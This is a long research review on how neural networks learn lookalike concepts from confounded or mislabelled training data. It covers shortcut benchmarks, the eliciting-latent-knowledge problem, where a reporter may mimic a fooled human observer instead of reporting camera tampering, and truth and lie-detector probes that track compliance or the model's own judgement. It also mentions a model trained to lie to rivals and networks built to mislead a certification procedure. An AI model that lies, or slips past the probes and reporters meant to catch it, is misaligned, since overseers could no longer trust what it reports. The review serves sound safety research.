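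These results are evidence against the idea that a pretrained model will infer the trainer's intended concept from confounded examples. A model that always relies on the stronger feature will learn the wrong concept whenever the trainer intended the weaker one. Qwen3-1.7B's pretraining data surely included Spanish prose and English code, yet the model still relied on language.

### Naming the intended feature

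The study also tested prompts that told the model which feature to use. One prompt instructed it to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. The comparison prompt had the same form but named no feature.

Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned model towards it in a large majority of cases, including most of those where the named feature had been losing. The shift wasn't always enough to make the feature win, and the model moved away from some of the strongest features when they were named. The averaged probe barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. Naming therefore changed the model's answer much more than its encoding of the passage, so it works, like refitting, by changing how the model uses its features.

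Fine-tuning made every safety-related feature stronger in Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights, than in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The gain was large for harmful advice and smaller for the others. Naming worked well for all of these features, even lying. Without naming, most of them still ranked near the bottom, and the probes improved less than the fine-tuned model did. Qwen3.6-27B also belongs to a newer generation, so its size may not be the only cause. In a separate check on 100 pairs, the probe ranking was almost the same in four other models with 7 to 32 billion weights, which suggests that scale alone does little to reorder the features a probe picks up.

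A trainer who can produce some separating examples can also add them to the training set. In the study, adding one of the two missing combinations, labelled by the weaker feature, gave the right answer on the other in 69 per cent of cases. It usually failed when the difference in strength between the features exceeded about 12.7 nats, and most of the failures involved lying and similar behaviours. Some failures are expected because two rules still fit the three labelled combinations.

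The study's author reports that AI tools carried out most of the experiments and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but puts the chance that the overall account is right at about 80 per cent. The largest worry is the generated passages, which the author only spot-checked. A model asked to write lies may write them in a recognisable style, so the strength of lying measured in these passages may differ from its strength in lies that people or models tell unprompted.

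### Shortcuts in large multimodal and language models

Researchers can't inspect all the pretraining data for confounds in models that people use without further training. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started with a model's mistakes. They collected 11,225 questions about pictures that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and selected the errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature. For example, ski poles might lead a model to label a walking person as skiing. For each selected error, they generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the feature.

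Fifteen models then answered the questions. The table gives the accuracy of five of them, in per cent:

| Model | Original misleading pictures | Generated misleading pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion weights | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion weights | 31.5 | 38.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 33.9 | 42.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
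| OpenAI o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

Yang and colleagues chose questions that had already fooled a strong model, so the low scores don't show how often these models take shortcuts in ordinary use. Comparing model sizes is more informative. The larger Llama did better than the smaller one on ordinary questions but worse on misleading ones, and the two Qwen models differed little. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

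Asking the models to reason step by step helped only a little. Warning them that the picture might contain misleading features helped more, raising GPT-4o's score from 16 to 42 per cent on the original pictures. The warning is a weaker hint than naming the intended feature, since the model still has to work out which feature is misleading.

Fine-tuning on generated pictures had the largest effect. It raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent on kinds of shortcut that the training pictures had not included. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to attend to the whole scene. But it may have partly learned a lookalike rule, which is to avoid the obvious answer. That rule fitted the training set equally well, because the most prominent feature suggested the wrong answer in every training picture. It could also explain why the model's accuracy on ordinary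 questions fell by about 14 points.

Language models also learn shortcuts from post-training data. *Chunky Post-Training* found that Tülu3 models of all sizes had learned to give short replies in Malay and Indonesian, and to use a particular format for mathematical solutions when a request included a character's backstory. Broad pretraining evidently doesn't protect a model from confounded examples in later training.

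*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models use a sentence's grammatical pattern as a cue to its subject area, because certain patterns and subjects occurred together in their training data. People can exploit this to bypass a model's refusals. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, since nobody outside the companies can confirm that those models trained on the data in question. It also didn't test models that reason before they answer.

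Huh and colleagues predicted that larger models would make fewer false statements, provided their training data were diverse enough. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) examines a case where that condition fails. When two things are merely correlated in the training text, a model can treat the correlation as fact and confidently repeat the same error. The paper found that such errors persist in larger models and that detectors that look for low confidence or inconsistent answers miss them.

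## When the labeller cannot tell the lookalike from the target

A trainer can fix ordinary confounding by adding correctly labelled examples that separate the target from the lookalike, such as a blue square when no earlier square was blue. This doesn't work when the labels come from a sorter who can't tell jadeite from nephrite, because the sorter would mislabel the new examples in the same way.

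### Three fakes in a hundred

Suppose the sorter labels 100 stones "yes", of which 3 are really nephrite, and correctly labels 100 pieces of quartz "no". The network receives each stone's density as well as a photograph, so it could learn any of these rules:

| Rule | Errors on 97 jadeite (label: yes) | Errors on 3 nephrite (label: yes) | Errors on 100 quartz (label: no) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
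| "jadeite" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "jadeite or nephrite" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "looks like jadeite to the sorter" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network that learned exactly what the trainer wanted would score 98.5 per cent, while one that learned either lookalike would score 100. A network that learned a lookalike would also score higher on held-back stones from the same sorter.

A preference for simple rules might still lead a network to learn the target. One way to weigh simplicity against errors is to count the bits needed to write down a rule and a list of its exceptions. The exceptions to the rule "jadeite" are 3 of the 103 stones it rejects. There are 176,851 ways to choose 3 stones from 103, so the list takes log₂(176,851), or about 17 bits, and "jadeite" wins if it is more than 17 bits shorter than its rivals. With a hundred times as many stones of each kind, the list takes about 1,950 bits, while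 the rules stay the same length. More data of the same kind therefore strengthen the case for the lookalike, whereas in ordinary confounding they leave the two concepts tied.

Random mistakes are much less harmful. If the sorter mislabelled 3 stones in 100 at random, nothing about the stones would predict which ones, and "jadeite" would remain the best rule available. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) calls errors that depend on the features of the input *instance-dependent label noise*, and describes them as more realistic than errors that depend only on the class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) deliberately produces such errors by degrading images. For example, with enough speckle, a photograph of a bird starts to resemble a frog among leaves.

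Hiring more labellers helps only if they make different mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling as a measurement that depends on both the item and the person. If three sorters each get one stone in ten wrong, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong for 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent of stones. If all three get the same stones wrong, the majority verdict is wrong for 10 per cent.

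### Training a machine on smiles

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. More intelligent machines would then be built with the basic goal of producing human happiness, as recognised in this way. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would hardly miss a distinction that is trivial for people.

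In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answers that this confuses detecting that two pictures differ with deciding whether a new picture counts as a smile. Any computer can do the first by comparing pixels. The second requires a rule, and several rules may fit the training pictures. In his example, the training set has three smiles labelled "yes" and eight pictures of frowns, cats and vehicles labelled "no". A rule that accepts molecular smiley faces fits these eleven pictures as well as one that rejects them.

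Yudkowsky describes the labels as a "shadow" of the process that produced them. If a consideration never came up during labelling, the labels contain no information about it. For example, a machine can't learn from photographs of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether it is murder to switch off life support for a patient with severe brain damage, because no ancient Greek was ever on life support.

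The argument shows that the pictures don't determine which concept a machine would learn, but not that it would learn the one that includes molecular faces. Yudkowsky accepts that this depends on how the machine generalises. A model also trained on a lot of text about happiness has much more evidence than eleven pictures provide.

The molecular faces are also the easier part of the problem, since any labeller who saw one would reject it. Separating smiles from happiness is harder, because someone who judges by faces will label a convincing forced smile "happy", just as the sorter labels nephrite "jadeite". Yudkowsky adds that even a machine with a perfect concept of human smiles would be dangerous. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it was powerful enough, it could wire their faces into permanent smiles. That would break the link between smiling and happiness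 that held throughout its training.

### Definitions and distinctions

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, separates defining a category from making what he calls a *distinction*, which only has to tell members from non-members among the things the learner is likely to meet. People often define a category by pointing to examples and relying on the learner to extend it naturally.

Suppose someone grows up where all the dogs are small and black, and nothing else is both. "Small and black" perfectly distinguishes dogs from everything else there. In the wider world, the same distinction would count small black rocks as dogs and exclude white poodles, whereas a person who had formed the concept of a dog from the same animals would classify both correctly. Armstrong thinks neural networks typically fail in new settings because they extend a distinction when the trainer wanted them to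 extend a definition.

In an old story, Plato defines humans as featherless bipeds, and Diogenes presents him with a plucked chicken. Plato adds "with broad flat nails" to the definition. He never considers whether the chicken might be human, which suggests that his definition was only a distinction and that he relied on some other understanding of the category to correct it. The jade sorter has no other understanding to rely on. Judging by eye works where there is no nephrite, but when nephrite arrives, the sorter sees nothing wrong with it.

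Armstrong's contrast depends on the examples having a natural extension, and he allows that there may be several. The result can also depend on the order in which a learner meets new cases. Someone who knows only small black dogs and next meets wolves and Saint Bernards may group them all together. If that person later meets every kind of animal, they may settle on a category of dogs and wolves. They would have avoided that category if they had gone straight from small black dogs to the full range of animals.

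### Eliciting latent knowledge

A network may contain information that its labeller lacks. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train a network to report that information. Its example is a SmartVault, an automated building that protects a diamond. A network called the *predictor* receives camera footage and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the plan whose predicted footage people judge best. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so a plan that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal may look as good as one that protects the real diamond.

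A predictor that gets the footage right by predicting that someone will tamper with the camera must represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answer. Training could produce either a *direct translator*, which converts what the predictor represents into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the plan.

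| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the camera shows it | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no |
| A thief takes it after rigging the camera | no | yes |

The two reporters differ only on the last row, which a person working from the footage would wrongly label "yes". One such mistake makes the human simulator fit the training set better than the direct translator, just as the three nephrites made the lookalikes fit better. Christiano and colleagues suggest ways to reduce these mistakes, such as penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is clearly better, and rechecking examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter. They concentrate on error-free labels, which both reporters fit equally well, because a method that favoured the direct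 translator in that case would probably tolerate a few errors.

The goal is a method that works however the predictor reasons. One researcher proposes a training method, and another tries to describe a possible situation in which that method would produce a bad reporter.

One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the human observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks them and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer will then make errors in training, because the observer's false belief conflicts with the operator's correct label.

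The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a far more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. It gets all of the operator's tricks right, because the operator can use only ideas that people can have. It would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands. The proposal therefore supplies examples that distinguish a truthful reporter from one that simulates an ordinary human observer, but none that distinguish it from one that simulates an observer with the best possible human understanding.

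Another proposal is to penalise complexity, because the direct translator might be simpler than the human simulator. The translator only has to locate a few concepts, such as "diamond" and "room", in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world.

That advantage can disappear as the predictor grows. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, finding the people in a room may require many steps of translation. The human model stays the same size, so at some point simulating a person could be simpler than translating. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation time, since a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But this fails if the human simulator can answer the training questions with little computation.

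These counterexamples show that the operator's labels depend on people being able to understand every trick that matters, and that the complexity penalty depends on human concepts being easy to find in the network. They don't show that either proposal would fail in practice, because a counterexample only has to be possible.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality, telling the model the evaluator's quality each time, and then asking it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. No training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate. "What the best human evaluator would accept" may fit the training data as well as "what is true", so the model could learn either.

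### What truth probes respond to

If a language model represents whether a statement is true, a probe might find that representation without relying on the model's output. But researchers must train the probe on statements whose truth they know, and people generally believe those statements too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concedes that such probes may not measure truth, partly because language models learn largely by imitating human text. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a probe that is accurate on new statements may still be tracking a proxy for truth.

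Researchers usually score these probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks false answers above true ones scores 0.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses a simple game to demonstrate the problem. The prompt tells a language model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With an ally, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally prompts has fully confounded data. Jayabahu tested such probes on a model that had been trained by reward to play the game and lied to every rival. On rival prompts, where the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true value, the probes' average AUROC was 0.006 for the true value and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed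 answer.

Probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the 0.006 does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. But these probes also had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the value outright, so they may only have read a stored copy of it. In another model, two probes that were both perfect on allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals, so success on confounded data was almost no help in predicting which result to expect.

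### Tests with role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested published probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models, half from these characters and half from the ordinary assistant. Most probes separated the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones. The prompts alone could have told them which was which, however, so the researchers also placed both answers after the same role-play prompt.

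They then built three tests that set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- **Character's belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The wrong answer has them, and the right one has round brackets.

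The table gives the AUROC of three earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights:

| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
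| Simple statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Following instructions was therefore a more common lookalike for truth than the character's belief was. Only one earlier probe did well on the compliance test, and it scored 0 on the test for the character's belief. The new probe's training set included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, which separate truth from compliance. Its perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed its training set with these correlates in mind. Its score of 0.976 on role-play is better evidence that it learned truth, because its training set contained no role-played characters.

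Some other correlate probably remains. On Gemma 4, a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt. Because the researchers discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, their tests also can't separate what is true from what the model treats as true.

### The model's own judgement

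Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied cases where a model misjudges whether its own answer is correct. Four language models answered questions about mathematics and film actors. Lu then asked each model whether it believed its answers, and kept only the confident judgements. The informative cases were right answers the model rejected and wrong answers it endorsed.

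Lu trained simple probes to separate right answers that the model endorsed from wrong answers that it rejected, so correctness and the model's judgement were fully confounded. Such a probe should track whichever of the two shifts the average activations more, as with Spanish prose and English code.

In most layers, these probes ranked the wrong but endorsed answers above the right but rejected ones. Even probes trained on all the right and wrong answers, without information about the model's judgement, ranked them this way in all eight tests across the two subjects. Lu selected these conflicts deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often they arise in ordinary use.

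A probe that follows the model's judgement might help with eliciting latent knowledge by catching outputs that contradict that judgement, though it would miss cases where the judgement itself is wrong. But Lu measured the judgement by prompting the model, and a model could answer by predicting what a person would think.

### Truth and what people believe

Some methods try to avoid human labels on hard questions. One looks for a direction in the activations that gives contradictory statements opposite, confident scores, but "what a person would believe" can meet that condition as well as truth can. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods, along with others that train on easy questions and rely on the result generalising to harder ones. On political statements with separate labels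 for accuracy and political leaning, most methods picked up the leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. Performance on mathematics also fell when the prompt described a character who agreed with one of the solutions. No method was reliable, and combining the two approaches helped only partly, though the model tested had only 8 billion weights.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide the best evidence that probes do more than track belief, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They had models play historical figures, and compared falsehoods the figure would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that an invisible "aether" carries light. The direction in the activations that separated the two groups was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's direction (cosine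 −0.003), so the probe was not simply detecting what people of the period believed.

Fine-tuning a model to play these characters also raised the scores of their beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When challenged, the model defended these beliefs 14 per cent of the time. Role-play did somewhat affect the probe's scores, since the falsehoods a character believed kept higher scores than the matched falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The probe was also trained on statements that people today regard as true or false, so the experiment can distinguish truth from what people believed in Darwin's time, but not from what the labellers believed.

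## Tests that separate two known candidates

Once someone has named a likely lookalike, a trainer can test whether a network has learned it or the intended concept by using examples that fit only one of them, as in Dretske's test of whether a child has learned "water" or "oxygen". The trainer still has to choose the inputs, score the answers and decide when to stop testing.

### Why more data of the same kind cannot decide

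In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many different predictors that do about equally well on held-back data. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model in which each infected person infects β others a day for an average of *D* days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*.

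Suppose early case counts show a growth rate of 0.2 a day. Both β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 fit this rate. But in the model, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and under 5 per cent with the second. More early case counts would make the estimate of the growth rate more precise, but would not separate β from *D*.

D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. On the standard test pictures, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those pictures, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Copies that did better on the standard test did not reliably do better on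 the pixelated one, so the standard score was not a reliable way to pick the best copy for pixelated pictures.

Held-back data can even favour the lookalike. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so a network that used the marks could outscore one that used only the skin. But the marks would be missing in practice, because the network was supposed to help the doctor reach that judgement.

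### A lower bound for any learner

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove that confounded data limit every learning method, however large the training set. They consider *interventions*, deliberate changes such as painting a red square blue. Let *S* be the training set and *V* the set of candidate rules that fit it perfectly. Let *R*(*P*, *P*′) be the fraction of allowed interventions on which the candidates *P* and *P*′ give different answers. If a learner picks the rule *L*(*S*), then

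max over *P*\* in *V* of E[*R*(*L*(*S*), *P*\*)] ≥ ½ × max over *P*, *P*′ in *V* of *R*(*P*, *P*′),

where *P*\* is the true rule and E averages over any randomness in training. In words, at least one candidate has this property: if it is the truth, the learner's expected error on interventions is at least half the largest disagreement between any two candidates.

The proof uses the two candidates that disagree most, *P* and *P*′. Both fit the training set, so the learner receives the same data whichever is true, and its choice can't depend on which one is. Wherever the two disagree, the learner's answer conflicts with at least one of them. Its error rates against the two candidates therefore add up to at least their disagreement rate, *R*(*P*, *P*′), so at least one of those error rates is half of that or more.

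Changing one feature of a red square in the square detector's training set gives a blue square or a red circle. The rules "red" and "square" give opposite labels to each, so the bound is 50 per cent. A learner that chose between the two rules with equal probability would have an expected error of exactly 50 per cent, whichever rule was correct.

The bound depends on which combinations of features the data contain. The size of the training set doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the formula. If one picture in a thousand shows a red circle, a large enough training set will almost certainly include some, and they will rule out candidates. If red circles never occur, enlarging the training set doesn't change the bound.

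This doesn't mean that a network trained on confounded data must be wrong, since its built-in preferences may happen to favour the true rule.

### Accuracy by group

The most common measure for a known lookalike is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on whichever combination of label and suspected shortcut it classifies least accurately. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced both the measure and the Waterbirds data set. Recent work such as *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still uses worst-group accuracy as the main measure.

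Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures of birds, and the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of them. One network uses only the background. Another uses the bird and classifies 90 per cent of the pictures correctly, whether or not the background matches.

| Group | Pictures | Uses only the background | Goes by the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Land bird on land | 475 | 100% | 90% |
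| Waterbird on land | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Land bird on water | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Average over all pictures | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Average over the four groups | | 50% | 90% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 90% |

Anyone who chose by ordinary average accuracy would choose the network that ignores the birds. It gets every mismatched picture wrong, but those pictures make up only 5 per cent of the test.

Sagawa and colleagues found a real network very close to this one. After a single pass through the Waterbirds training set, it scored 93.8 per cent on average and 6.7 per cent on its worst group. They calculated the average by weighting each group by its share of the training set, because their test set puts half of each kind of bird on each background. Without that weighting, a network that used only the background would have averaged 50 per cent. Delzer and Bender report the plain average over groups,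 which was 51.1 per cent for their uncorrected network on squares whose brightness matched the background's in both classes.

The separating examples used for scoring must be new to the network. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds until it classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new pictures, its worst-group accuracy was only 60 per cent. It had apparently memorised many of the exceptions without learning to rely on the bird.

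Small groups make the worst-group score noisy. With 25 pictures in a group, a network whose true accuracy is 90 per cent will typically score 6 points too high or too low. The worst-group score is also biased downwards because it is the lowest of several noisy figures. A network that is truly 90 per cent accurate on each of four groups of 25 would have a worst-group score of about 84 per cent on average.

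A low score can also have causes other than a shortcut. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared data sets that researchers use to rank methods of preventing shortcuts. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on another image set, NICO++. To see how much of a task's difficulty came from the shortcut, they trained one network normally and another with extra weight on small groups, so that relying on the shortcut cost it more. They then calculated

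*K* = log(probability that the reweighted network gives to the worst group's correct labels / probability that the ordinary network gives to them).

*K* was 1.32 for Waterbirds, and replacing the backgrounds with plain grey lowered it. For NICO++ it was −0.47, even though methods scored only around 38 per cent on that set's worst group. Discouraging the shortcut did not help there, so the low worst-group score probably has another cause, such as pictures that are hard to classify. On a third set, ImageNetBG, an ordinary network did about equally well on every group, so there was no real worst group to improve.

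It also matters which group the network does worst on, because a single worst-group figure can't distinguish between two different faults. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyses a simplified classifier trained on fully confounded data. The classifier does worst on the mismatched groups, which were absent from training, if it uses the shortcut in the direction that worked in training, and worst on the matched groups if it uses the shortcut in the opposite direction, as an overcorrected network might.

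### Changing one feature at a time

Group scores compare different pictures, which may differ in many ways besides the suspected shortcut. A *counterfactual edit* changes one feature of a single input and leaves the rest alone. If *x* is an input and *x*′ is the same input after the edit, the rate of change over *n* inputs is

(1/*n*) × the number of inputs for which *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*).

If every background were replaced with its opposite, a network that uses only the background would change all its answers, and one that uses only the bird would change none. Calculating the fraction of answers that change doesn't require labeling the edited pictures, but someone has to know whether the right answer should change.

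Edits can also distinguish rules that combine two features. For the square detector, four edits give each of the rules that fit the training set a different pattern:

| Rule | Red square turned blue | Red square turned into a circle | Blue circle turned red | Blue circle turned into a square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "square" | same answer | changes | same answer | changes |
| "red" | changes | same answer | changes | same answer |
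| "red and square" | changes | changes | same answer | same answer |
| "red or square" | same answer | same answer | changes | changes |

If a tester pools the edits from both starting pictures, changing either feature flips half the answers under both "red and square" and "red or square", so the pooled results can't separate the two rules. Recording where each edit started avoids this problem. The accuracy by cue that Scimeca and colleagues measure has the same weakness when they average it over the whole grid.

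D'Amour and colleagues edited sentences to test language models that score how similar two sentences are. They had each model compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. A model that ignored gender would give both comparisons the same score. They then measured how closely the difference between the scores correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. Across 100 models that differed only in their random seeds, this correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, while scores on the ordinary test all lay between 0.87 and 0.90. The models therefore relied on gender to very different degrees, which their ordinary test scores barely reflected.

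### Choosing edits by elimination

With many candidates, trying every edit is slow, and many edits reveal nothing because all the candidates give the same answer. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a procedure that runs only the informative ones. Each intervention has a cost, which measures how far it departs from the original input. The tester sets a cost limit and then works as follows:

1. List the candidate rules and keep every one that fits the data already observed.
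2. Among the interventions within the cost limit, find one on which at least two remaining candidates disagree. The default is the cheapest.
3. Run it on the system under test and record the answer.
4. Discard every candidate that predicted a different answer.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no intervention within the limit separates any of the remaining candidates.

Suppose the rules "red", "square", "red and square", and "red or square" all fit the training set. The tester starts with a red square and may change one feature at a time. The tester turns the square blue and the network still answers "yes", which eliminates "red" and "red and square". The tester then turns the original red square into a circle. If the network answers "no", only "square" is left. One yes-or-no answer can distinguish at most two possibilities, so no method could guarantee identifying one of four rules in fewer than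 two tests.

When the procedure ends, several candidates may remain, but they all agree on every intervention within the limit. If the true rule was on the original list, it is still among them, because it never gave a wrong prediction. In that case, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the system's response to those interventions, including the ones nobody ran. Khanzadeh and colleagues call this guarantee a *certificate*. A tester can check whether the remaining candidates agree without knowing which one is true, but can't check in the same way whether the true rule was on the original list.

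Testing the network on the edited examples shows which rule it follows, while having the labeller label them shows which rule the trainer wants, provided the labeller can answer correctly. A sorter who can't tell nephrite from jadeite would give both the same label, and the procedure would then select the lookalike.

### Coloured digits

Khanzadeh and colleagues tried this on pictures of three handwritten digits. If the first digit is small (0 to 4), it selects the left of the other two digits, and if it is large (5 to 9), it selects the right. The correct answer is "yes" if the selected digit is large. In the confounded pictures, large digits were always coloured close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could apply the whole rule using colour instead of shape.

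The researchers trained ordinary convolutional networks on these pictures, then edited one digit at a time by recolouring it or swapping it for a digit of the other size. The table gives the percentage of edited pictures on which the networks disagreed with the shape rule. In two of the three versions, a small share of digits had a random colour.

| Training pictures | No random colours | 1 digit in 100 | 1 digit in 10 |
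|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.4% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| 10,000 | 26.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% |
| 60,000 | 26.5% | 13.3% | 3.2% |

After 60,000 pictures, the error on ordinary held-out pictures was 0.0, 0.1 and 0.4 per cent respectively. A trainer who chose by that test would have picked the networks that had learned the wrong rule.

A rule based entirely on colour disagrees with the shape rule on only 26.6 per cent of these edits, because many of them leave both rules with the same answer, for instance by altering a digit that the pointer doesn't select. The fully confounded networks' disagreement of 26 per cent is therefore close to what complete reliance on colour would produce, and doesn't mean that they went by colour about a quarter of the time. A rate of change or disagreement is hard to interpret without knowing what each candidate would score. The lower bound implies that any learner trained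 on these pictures must have an expected error of at least 13.3 per cent on the edits if the less favourable of the two rules is true.

To test the elimination procedure, Khanzadeh and colleagues built networks that were easier to inspect. A separate small network reduced each of the three digits to a single number, and the answer depended on those three numbers. In a simpler version of the task, with only pure red and pure green, each number was a yes or no that could follow shape, colour, both or either, like the square detector's four rules. Three digits with four possible rules each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidates.

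When colour and size agreed for every digit in training, the networks went by colour. When they disagreed for one digit in a hundred, the networks went by shape in 84 per cent of cases, and when they disagreed for at least one in ten, this rose to 98 per cent. But these networks had extra help, because training also rewarded each small network for reporting its digit's size, and they trained on about a million pictures. The ordinary networks in the table did not have that help. After 60,000 pictures with one random colour in a hundred, they still made half as many errors as a pure colour rule.

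For the 64 candidates, the procedure had to test at most six image edits to certify all edits of up to two changes per picture. No method could guarantee fewer tests. With continuous colours, it tested an average of 13.6 of the roughly 212 allowed edits per picture. The remaining candidates had to agree on the probability of a "yes" to within 0.05. Choosing edits at random until the candidates agreed took more than eight times as many.

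That limit allowed colour changes totalling half the green-to-red scale and no digit swaps. Doubling the limit to allow swaps raised the average to 37.6 edits. The researchers then checked the certificates by running every permitted intervention, and found no errors in 1,728 runs where the true rule was among the candidates.

### Certificates that failed

The true rule wasn't always among the candidates. The researchers had estimated the possible responses to each digit from other people's handwriting, and in 4 per cent of pictures at least one digit fell outside their estimates. Twelve per cent of the certificates for those pictures were wrong.

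A more serious failure occurred in three networks designed to mislead the procedure. Each had a unit that seemed to represent the pointer, but the network used a separate path to decide which digit the pointer selected. Certificates based on recolouring and swapping digits were still correct, because some candidates accurately predicted the effects of those edits. The researchers then also allowed interventions that set the pointer unit to a chosen value. Every candidate wrongly predicted that setting this unit could change the answer. The procedure had no reason to test that prediction because the candidates all agreed on it, and at the higher testing limit 97 per cent of runs ended in a false certificate.

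In the simpler version, similar networks had a pointer unit that gave the correct size for 99 per cent of digits with mismatched colours. A probe on that unit would have suggested that the networks relied on shape, but their answers followed colour and the networks never used the unit to produce them.

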